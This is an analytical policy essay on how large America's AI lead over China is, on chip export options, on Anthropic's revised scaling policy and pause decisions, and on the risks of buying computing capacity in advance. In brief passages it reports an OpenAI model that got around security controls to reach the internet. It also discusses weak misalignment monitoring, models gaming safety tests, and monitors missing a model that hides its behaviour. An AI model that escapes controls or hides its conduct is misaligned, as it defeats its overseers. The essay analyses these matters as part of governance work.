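Suppose the best American model is six points ahead of the best Chinese model on some index, and American scores have been rising by one point a month. The lead is then six months. If American scores have recently been rising 1.9 times as fast, as METR found for Anthropic, the same six points are only 3.2 months of progress. The lead in months has nearly halved, although the Chinese model is no closer in ability.

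These comparisons use released models, so they can mismeasure the lead if companies use their best models internally before releasing them. If American companies typically do this for four months and Chinese companies for one, the true lead is three months longer than it appears, or nine months instead of the original six. Two careful analysts looking at the same six-point gap could therefore report leads of three months and nine months.

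Estimates of the American lead depend just as much on the choice of test. DeepSeek shook confidence in that lead in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December, so the lead was about four months counting from the preview and under two counting from the full release. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, was close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had put the American lead at two or three years.

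DeepSeek's success changed estimates of America's lead over China in AI, but it did little to settle the argument about chip sales. The company reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, with a final run that cost under $6 million, and many people concluded that good engineering could make up for a lack of chips. But Nvidia had been free to sell the H800 to China until American officials tightened the rules in October 2023. Opponents of sales could therefore cite V3 as proof that a gap in the controls had helped China.

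Chinese companies may also have narrowed the gap by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article by Pensalwar and six colleagues at Yale, calls this theft and considers it as serious a weakness as leaky chip controls. Distillation makes the American lead harder to estimate. A company that copies can stay a few months behind as long as it has something to copy, but this does not show that it could overtake the leader, or keep up if American companies stopped releasing their best models. Distillation may also raise scores on familiar tests more than performance on new kinds of work.

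Finally, a country can lead in AI capability and still trail in using it. Pensalwar argues that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. If so, a country whose best model is six months behind could still get more economic or military benefit from AI this year. An official who is told that China is six months behind should ask which models were compared, on what tests, and whether the figure is about building AI or using it. The official should also ask how much the estimate would change under another reasonable method, because the right decision for a nine-month gap may be wrong for a three-month one.

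### Selling, renting and refusing

Suppose an AI chip works for five years. If America sells China 100,000 of them, China gets 500,000 chip-years of computing, and if the American government regrets the sale after a year, it can do nothing about the remaining 400,000. If a data centre outside China rents out the same chips instead, the government can cut off access after the first year, and China gets only 100,000 chip-years.

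| Option | What Washington can still change | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited sales | Future shipments | Every chip delivered, for as long as it works |
| Capped licences | Future shipments and the size of the cap | The same, for fewer chips |
| Rented access | Access to the chips, within months | Models already trained and skills already learned |
| Refusal | The ban itself | A rival supplier that grew up behind it |

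A cap limits the damage from a bad forecast but doesn't make the sale any easier to reverse. The January cap was also tied to the wrong quantity, since it rose with American purchases of the H200 regardless of AI progress or the American lead. Officials could instead have named conditions under which they would stop issuing licences, such as a Chinese model coming within a certain distance of the best American one.

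Renting chips to Chinese companies is easier to reverse than selling them, but it still carries risks. A company that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model after its access ends, and if it publishes the weights, others can keep copies too. A year of access at a critical time could matter more than five years at another. The government also has to know who the customers are, which is difficult when companies rent through intermediaries.

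Cutting off access also does harm, much of it to other countries. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. The November rule puts at risk the projects that relied on Chinese customers. A government may therefore hesitate to use its power to cut off a customer, and that power is worth less if using it would upset a trade truce. Asked about the delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said.

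In 2026, American policy was in one respect stricter about Chinese companies using AI chips abroad than about importing them into China, although access abroad is easier to reverse. Under the January rule, officials reviewed a Chinese company's request to import H200s into China case by case, but presumed they would refuse the same company if it wanted the chips for a site in Malaysia. In November they restricted renting almost everywhere. A reasonable defence is that data centres abroad could have newer chips than the H200, but officials could have addressed this by limiting which chips Chinese companies may rent, while keeping the ability to switch them off.

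In December 2025 the administration could have offered Chinese companies fixed-term rentals of H200s in data centres run by American companies. This would have brought in some revenue and kept some Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips. But it would have created less dependence than selling the chips, because companies that know Washington can cut them off will want Huawei as a second supplier. Any companies that did not already know of that risk will have learned of it from the November rule.

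Refusing to sell AI chips to China can have lasting effects, although it looks cautious because no chips would have to be recalled. It is formally the most reversible policy, since a president could approve sales tomorrow. But after several years of improving its chips and software while supplying the Chinese market, Huawei will not go back to being a minor supplier, and it may start selling to the rest of the world. How harmful this would be depends on how much faster Huawei grows because of the ban, which nobody has measured well.

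The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months, which limits this risk somewhat if Congress actually reconsiders it then. At the growth rates in the example, Huawei's output would be about 22 percent higher after 18 months without sales than after 18 months with them. By then officials would have far better evidence on how fast AI is improving and whether Chinese companies can train the best models without American chips. They could make that evidence more useful by writing down now which results would lead them to lift or extend the ban.

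## Anthropic's promise to pause and the condition of a lead

Anthropic has tried to specify in advance which results would make it stop developing its models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a weaker one, which commits it to delaying a dangerous model only in certain situations, mainly when it has a significant lead over its competitors.

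### A pause written as an if-then rule

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments, each of which named a capability and the safeguards it required. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic needed stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company had to hold the model back until that protection was ready. Like the triggers in the Thames plan, the rule didn't require anyone to forecast when the capability would arrive.

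Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what later models would be able to do.

The policy still depended on other kinds of forecasts. In a post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped other companies would adopt similar rules, that a model crossing a threshold would persuade those companies and governments that the danger was real, and that governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company. The first hope largely came true, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, but the other two mostly did not.

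The promise was never absolute. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might drop important commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

### Stricter safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the chemical and biological weapons threshold that requires those safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out.

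Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

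The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. By Anthropic's own figures from January 2025, an early version added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model. The company says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", but doesn't give a total.

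Suppose the safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 60 units if the model is dangerous. They are then worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1/60, or about 1.7 percent. Waiting for proof would have been a mistake, and the company could relax the classifiers later if they proved unnecessary. A pause is a much greater burden, and a company that loses its lead during one may never regain it.

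Anthropic also made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet that month. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the weights. The company explained that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards than from theft. This may be right, but the change shows a weakness of if-then rules that a company writes for itself. When the company is close to meeting a rule's condition, it can still change what the rule requires.

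### What version 3 promises

By early 2026 Anthropic had concluded that the old policy would not work at higher capability levels. Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, the American government was more interested in competitiveness than safety, and some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so they would be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

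Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally, but an appendix describes three situations in which it commits to doing more because of how its competitors are behaving.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
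|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To do at least as well as they do, delaying if necessary |
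| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race against careless competitors, so the policy leaves out what is probably the most dangerous outcome.

Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead in months or in capability, or say how it would measure one. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. This gives it wide discretion, since estimates of the American lead over China ranged from three to nine months within a single year.

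People who work for the company would make that judgment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. The officer also interprets the policy, which presumably includes deciding what "significant" means. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board must approve it, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Outside reviewers may comment on the assessment, and Anthropic must sometimes invite them to, but they don't decide whether the lead is real.

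### What changed between February and July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) described this as clarifying a freedom it already had. The addition gives some indication of the company's intentions but doesn't commit it to anything.

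A more important change was to the definition of "highly capable", a condition that must be met for the promise to delay to apply. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if the pace of progress doubles from the fastest sustained before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

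Doubling the pace is demanding because it requires two normal years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods together make AI training nine times as effective in a normal year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective in a year (9 × 9).

Under the July version, the threshold also isn't met if AI is making research much faster than it would otherwise be but something else is slowing progress, so that the overall pace stays steady. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might then continue rather than accelerate. But a model that can do most of a laboratory's research could be dangerous even if progress is steady.

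### Does a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument for the new policy is that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one company pauses to build safeguards and the others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace. The company that paused will also be less able to do safety research on the best models or influence anyone else.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley used illustrative numbers to argue that stopping alone is a bad bet. The example assumes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60 percent if another company gets there first. The conclusion follows if stopping guarantees that the other company gets there first, but a short pause by a company with a lead wouldn't necessarily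 do that.

People who defend the new policy also say that outsiders had mistaken the old one for a promise that Anthropic could not take back. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It thinks the new risk reports and safety plans are useful, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

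Critics answer that a promise that lapses under competition fails when it is most needed. A company far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful and may not need a promise. In a close race, a company loses customers and investors' confidence with every week of delay. An earlier commitment is one of the few things that could hold it back, while collecting information about risks doesn't stop it from taking them.

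The critics are right about the purpose of a commitment, but that doesn't mean Anthropic would have kept the old one. If a company is going to break its promise under pressure, announcing this in advance at least gives governments time to respond. Anthropic's honesty would be more useful if it had also said how close a rival must be before the promise lapses.

### Two estimates, either of which can prevent a pause

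We can use Dearnaley's figures to see how the decision to pause depends on both the risk and the lead. Suppose that things go well 80 percent of the time if the company continues, 90 percent if it pauses and stays ahead, and 60 percent if a rival overtakes it during the pause. If there is a 20 percent chance of being overtaken, pausing leads to a good outcome

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent

of the time, so the company should pause. The next table shows what happens if it gets one of its estimates wrong.

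| What the company believes | Chance of success if it continues | Chance of success if it pauses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 80 percent | 84 percent | Pause |
| A rival has a 40 percent chance of overtaking it | 80 percent | 78 percent | Continue |
| Continuing is safer than it really is | 86 percent | 84 percent | Continue |

Either error makes the company continue, which lowers the true chance of success by four percentage points. The company has to get both estimates roughly right to pause when it should.

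With these figures, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. The company therefore needs to be only 67 percent sure of staying ahead, but the standard in Anthropic's policy is "clear evidence", which sounds much stricter.

Suppose Anthropic must be 90 percent confident that it has a significant lead before its promise to pause applies. If three months counts as significant and the company's estimates of its lead have a typical error of three months, it would have to estimate its lead at 6.8 months. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if the true lead were six months, the estimate would be high enough only 39 percent of the time. If the company's tests also detected a serious risk 70 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error were independent, it would delay in only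 27 percent of the cases in which it should.

An overconfident company would pause more often than a well-calibrated one, because a rule that requires certainty before a precaution leads people who are honest about their uncertainty to take fewer precautions. If the company thought its typical error was one month when it was really three, it would pause whenever it estimated its lead at 4.3 months or more. With a true lead of six months, its estimate would reach that threshold 72 percent of the time. It would also pause by mistake more often. With a true lead of only one month, it would wrongly conclude that it had a significant lead 14 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the well-calibrated company.

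The burden of proof also differs between the two halves of the test. Anthropic needs a strong argument that the model is safe, so doubt about the risk is a reason to delay. But it also needs clear evidence that no rival is close, and doubt about that is a reason to go ahead. Such doubt is hard to remove because nobody outside a rival company can easily see what models it has in training.

### Has the threshold been crossed?

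In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's findings to argue that Anthropic seemed to have met it already.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled, which is the threshold. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up runs from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check whether the first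 condition for a delay has been met.

METR raised a similar doubt about the earlier models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What METR made of the claim that risk was low

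Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also claimed that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR examined this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals.

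They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

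An argument that a model is safe because it isn't very capable stops working as models improve. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only to highly capable models, so the company will need a different safety argument when the promise takes effect. If its methods can't detect higher risk, it may wrongly believe it has a good argument.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. The company's assessment finds low risk 95 percent of the time when the risk really is low, but also 70 percent of the time when it is high. After a reassuring assessment, the chance that the risk is high is

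0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 16 percent.

The assessment lowered the estimate by only four points, so it should hardly affect the decision. Better methods may not be available soon. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that models may simply have learned to do well on the tests.

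### How other companies treat their rivals' conduct

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant companies adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did.

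One advantage of OpenAI's clause over Anthropic's is that anyone can observe a rival's release, while a company has to estimate its own lead. But OpenAI's clause also lets a single careless company loosen everyone else's safeguards. If each firm's caution depends on the others', they may all end up less careful than any of them wanted. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors pushes toward more caution, but it applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety.

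### A delay outside the promise

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as voluntary. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.

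This is good evidence that a company can pause in a close race. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. It is harder to tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a public deception.

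OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around its security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. If two rivals each pause for six weeks, they fall behind everyone else but not each other.

Even so, six weeks is short compared with what Amodei thinks the problem requires. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. No American company leads its domestic rivals by a year, so none could take that long alone without losing its lead.

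The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both agree that a longer slowdown requires coordination, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs, and neither can forecast that with much confidence.

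Anthropic could strengthen its existing promise without waiting for an agreement. It could state in months how large a lead counts as significant, name the tests it would use, and ask outside evaluators who already work inside the company to estimate the lead before a decision is urgent. It could also promise a short delay that doesn't depend on the lead, and extend it only if the lead proves real. The 14-day wait is a small version of this.

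Another option is to trigger pauses automatically. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This doesn't require anyone to estimate a competitor's progress. But such a system can only respond to behaviour it detects, so it does little about a model that hides what it is doing.

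Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is close to the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023, except that its American rivals would have to follow it too. The companies could then pause without first working out which of them was ahead, although Congress would still have to decide how much of the lead over China it was willing to give up.

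## Buying computing capacity years ahead of revenue

AI companies commit to chips and data centres long before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, and that a gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, it still had to pay for much of the computing it had reserved.

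Suppliers also need the commitment so they can borrow against it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Other companies finance the buildings and chips, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay.

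Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. By November, Anthropic's obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion and ran until 2045, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

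### Which commitments can change

Some of these obligations are much firmer than others. The figures below come from two readings of Anthropic's stock market filing: *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Commitment | Size | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276.2 billion | Late delivery delays payment, but low use does not reduce it |
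| Capacity from SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |
| Conditional or terminable arrangements | $213.8 billion | A right to terminate, or a supplier's failure to get financing, facilities or permits |
| Leased chips in dedicated data centres | Not separately stated | Anthropic secures the space early and orders chips once its needs are clearer |

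Little of this flexibility helps in the near term, because only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027. Some of the flexibility also belongs to the suppliers, so Anthropic could lose capacity when it needs it most. SpaceX can leave as easily as Anthropic can, and $34.9 billion of capacity from a company called Lambda depends on Lambda securing a lease on its building.

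### What OpenAI expected and what happened

OpenAI is privately held, so outsiders know less about its contracts. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, put its computing commitments at about $750 billion in September but did not show how much of that OpenAI could cancel, delay or resell. OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 are easier to check. The expected figures below come from Huxiu, a Chinese business news site.

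| Measure | Expected | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $70 billion or more by the end of 2026 | About $50 billion at the end of November |
| Cash burned in 2026 | About $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Latest funding round | $30 billion | Target cut to $20 billion, with about $11 billion raised by 6 November |

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that revenue had hardly moved in two months and was about 20 percent below what OpenAI had expected internally. This implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion for November. The year-end forecast required 40 percent growth in one quarter, which would have looked reasonable after growth of nearly 50 percent in the previous quarter.

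In September, news outlets reported a second $70 billion figure, this one for OpenAI's current annualized revenue rather than a forecast. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that OpenAI's own accounting put this revenue at $50 billion, and that the $70 billion figure restated it by Anthropic's method. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

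Annualized revenue is partly a forecast. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. The figure will be too high if customers leave or use less.

Actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, though the loss on each dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in company shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including that pay brings the loss to the $13.5 billion that Landymore reports.

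A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can survive a bad quarter. But *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI projected a cash outflow of about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves about $233 billion, so OpenAI would still have to find roughly $100 billion.

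These misses suggest that OpenAI's ranges for 2028 should be very wide. In October the company predicted revenue less than three months ahead, and by the end of November it was already a fifth below its expectations. The misses don't prove that OpenAI was overconfident, meaning that its ranges were too narrow, because the reports contain single figures, not ranges.

### Wrong by a year

Amodei described the same problem from the buyer's side. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, after growing tenfold a year. If he assumed that this would continue, he would expect $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could reserve $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold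 a year, or $100 billion if the second tenfold increase came a year late.

He therefore planned to buy less than the trend suggested, and accepted that Anthropic might have too little capacity if growth continued. He said that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He runs one of their main rivals, so his remark is weak evidence about them, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his motives.

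Anthropic's revenue growth after that would have been hard to plan for. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought annualized revenue to $42 billion by mid-August. Actual third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion a year, so it had grown even faster than the trend he considered too risky to bet on. But revenue rose only 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. That compounds to about 4.6 times a year, which is slower than the fivefold growth that would have bankrupted a company planning for tenfold.

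Anthropic bought too little computing capacity in advance, which raised its costs. In a statement quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the company said it used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It named this as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss.

Anthropic could now have the opposite problem. About $70.7 billion of its obligations falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over those months would be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace. The obligations would take 87 percent of revenue in the first case and 37 percent in the second. Anthropic does have a cushion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131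 billion on hand before its stock market listing.

### A rule for buying once

Economists study a simple version of this choice called the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few, which is mainly lost profit, and Co the cost of having one too many. An extra unit saves Cu if demand turns out to be higher than the order, and wastes Co if it doesn't. The buyer should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when the chance that demand is no higher than the order is

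Cu/(Cu + Co).

If each unit of shortage costs three times as much as each unit of surplus, the buyer should order enough to meet demand 75 percent of the time. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a median of 100 units. The 75 percent point is 0.674 standard deviations above the median. A buyer who thinks the standard deviation is 10 units orders 106.7. If it is really 30, she should have ordered 120.2.

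| Relative costs | Order if the spread is 10 | Order if the spread is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage costs three times as much as surplus | 106.7 | 120.2 |
| Surplus costs three times as much as shortage | 93.3 | 79.8 |

So the same overconfidence can lead a company to buy too little or too much, because it keeps the purchase too close to the company's median forecast. It leads to overbuilding only if a surplus would cost the company more than a shortage.

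The rule makes this error look fairly harmless, but it assumes that the hundredth unused unit does no more damage than the first. Under that assumption, if the less expensive mistake costs 1 per unit and the more expensive one costs 3, the well-calibrated buyer's mistakes cost her 38.1 on average and the overconfident buyer's cost 42.3, only 11 percent more.

### When a surplus can end the company

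Suppose each unit of shortage still costs three times as much as each unused unit, but the company has enough reserves to pay for only 40 unused units, and any more will bankrupt it. The overconfident buyer orders 106.7 units, so the company goes bankrupt if demand is below 66.7. She thinks the chance of this is about 1 in 2,300, when it is actually about 13 percent.

The well-calibrated buyer does no better if she follows the rule mechanically, because she orders 120.2 and has about a one in four chance of bankruptcy. To keep that chance to 1 percent, she can order only about 70, far below her median forecast. An overconfident buyer with the same limit would order 106.7, believing that this meets it. When bankruptcy is possible, overconfidence can lead to buying far too much, even though a shortage costs more per unit than a surplus. This is why Amodei's decision to forgo the most optimistic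 growth makes sense.

A company that buys too much computing capacity can still use the excess for research. In a simplified example Amodei gave on the podcast, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Revenue can fall by a third before the company loses money, and moving the unused capacity to research gives it stronger models. But Amodei thinks each extra dollar of research adds less than the last, and the company can't repay lenders with research results.

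### Rivals and other people's money

The rule also leaves out the buyer's own effect on demand. An AI company with more computing may train a better model and take its rivals' customers. Amodei asked his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, whether there was much to gain from buying $1 trillion of computing a year instead of $300 billion. Patel answered that there was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

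This competition can leave the industry with too much capacity. If three companies each build for half the market, they will have capacity for one and a half times the demand, even though each plan looked reasonable by itself. The companies also raise one another's costs. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in another interview that computing prices will rise if the leading AI companies outbid everyone else.

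A company will also buy too much if others pay for part of its surplus. Suppose a surplus costs 3 per unit and a shortage costs 1. With a spread of 30, the right order is 79.8. If lenders, landlords and the public bear two thirds of the cost of any surplus, the company pays only 1 per unused unit, the same as for a shortage, so it orders 100, even though each unused unit still costs 3 in total.

Lenders already carry some of this risk. Augment Pulse described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom would support the chips' value for the safest group of lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying and nobody wanted the used chips, Broadcom and the lenders would lose money.

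Lenders can refuse a risky loan or charge more interest for it, but electricity customers usually have no such choice. Some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. If a utility builds power stations and lines for a data centre that closes early, and the contract doesn't cover their cost, regulators may let the utility charge its other customers. Taxpayers also lose if governments gave up tax revenue to attract the project or later rescue the lenders. Regulators can reduce these losses by requiring the company to pay a deposit and commit to minimum payments before construction, which would also make its own estimate of the cost of surplus capacity more accurate.

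### Resale and stages

If a company can rent out capacity it doesn't need, a surplus costs it less. In the example where a surplus costs 3 and a shortage costs 1, recovering 2 of the 3 makes the costs equal and raises the right order from 79.8 to 100. A shortage costs less if the company can rent more capacity at short notice. If a surplus costs 1 and renting cuts the cost of a shortage from 3 to 1, the right order falls from 120.2 to 100.

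In both cases the buyer should now order exactly the median, whatever the spread. An overconfident buyer would therefore place the same order as a well-calibrated one, so flexible contracts can protect a company that doesn't know it is overconfident.

The protection is weaker when the whole industry is surprised in the same way. If demand for AI disappoints, many companies will try to rent out spare capacity at once. After the report of OpenAI's flat revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12 percent in a day, though Nvidia's troubles in Washington were also depressing AI stocks. If demand surges, many companies will want short-term capacity at the same time, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. A careful buyer should assume that spare capacity will resell poorly in a slump and that extra capacity will be expensive to rent in a boom.

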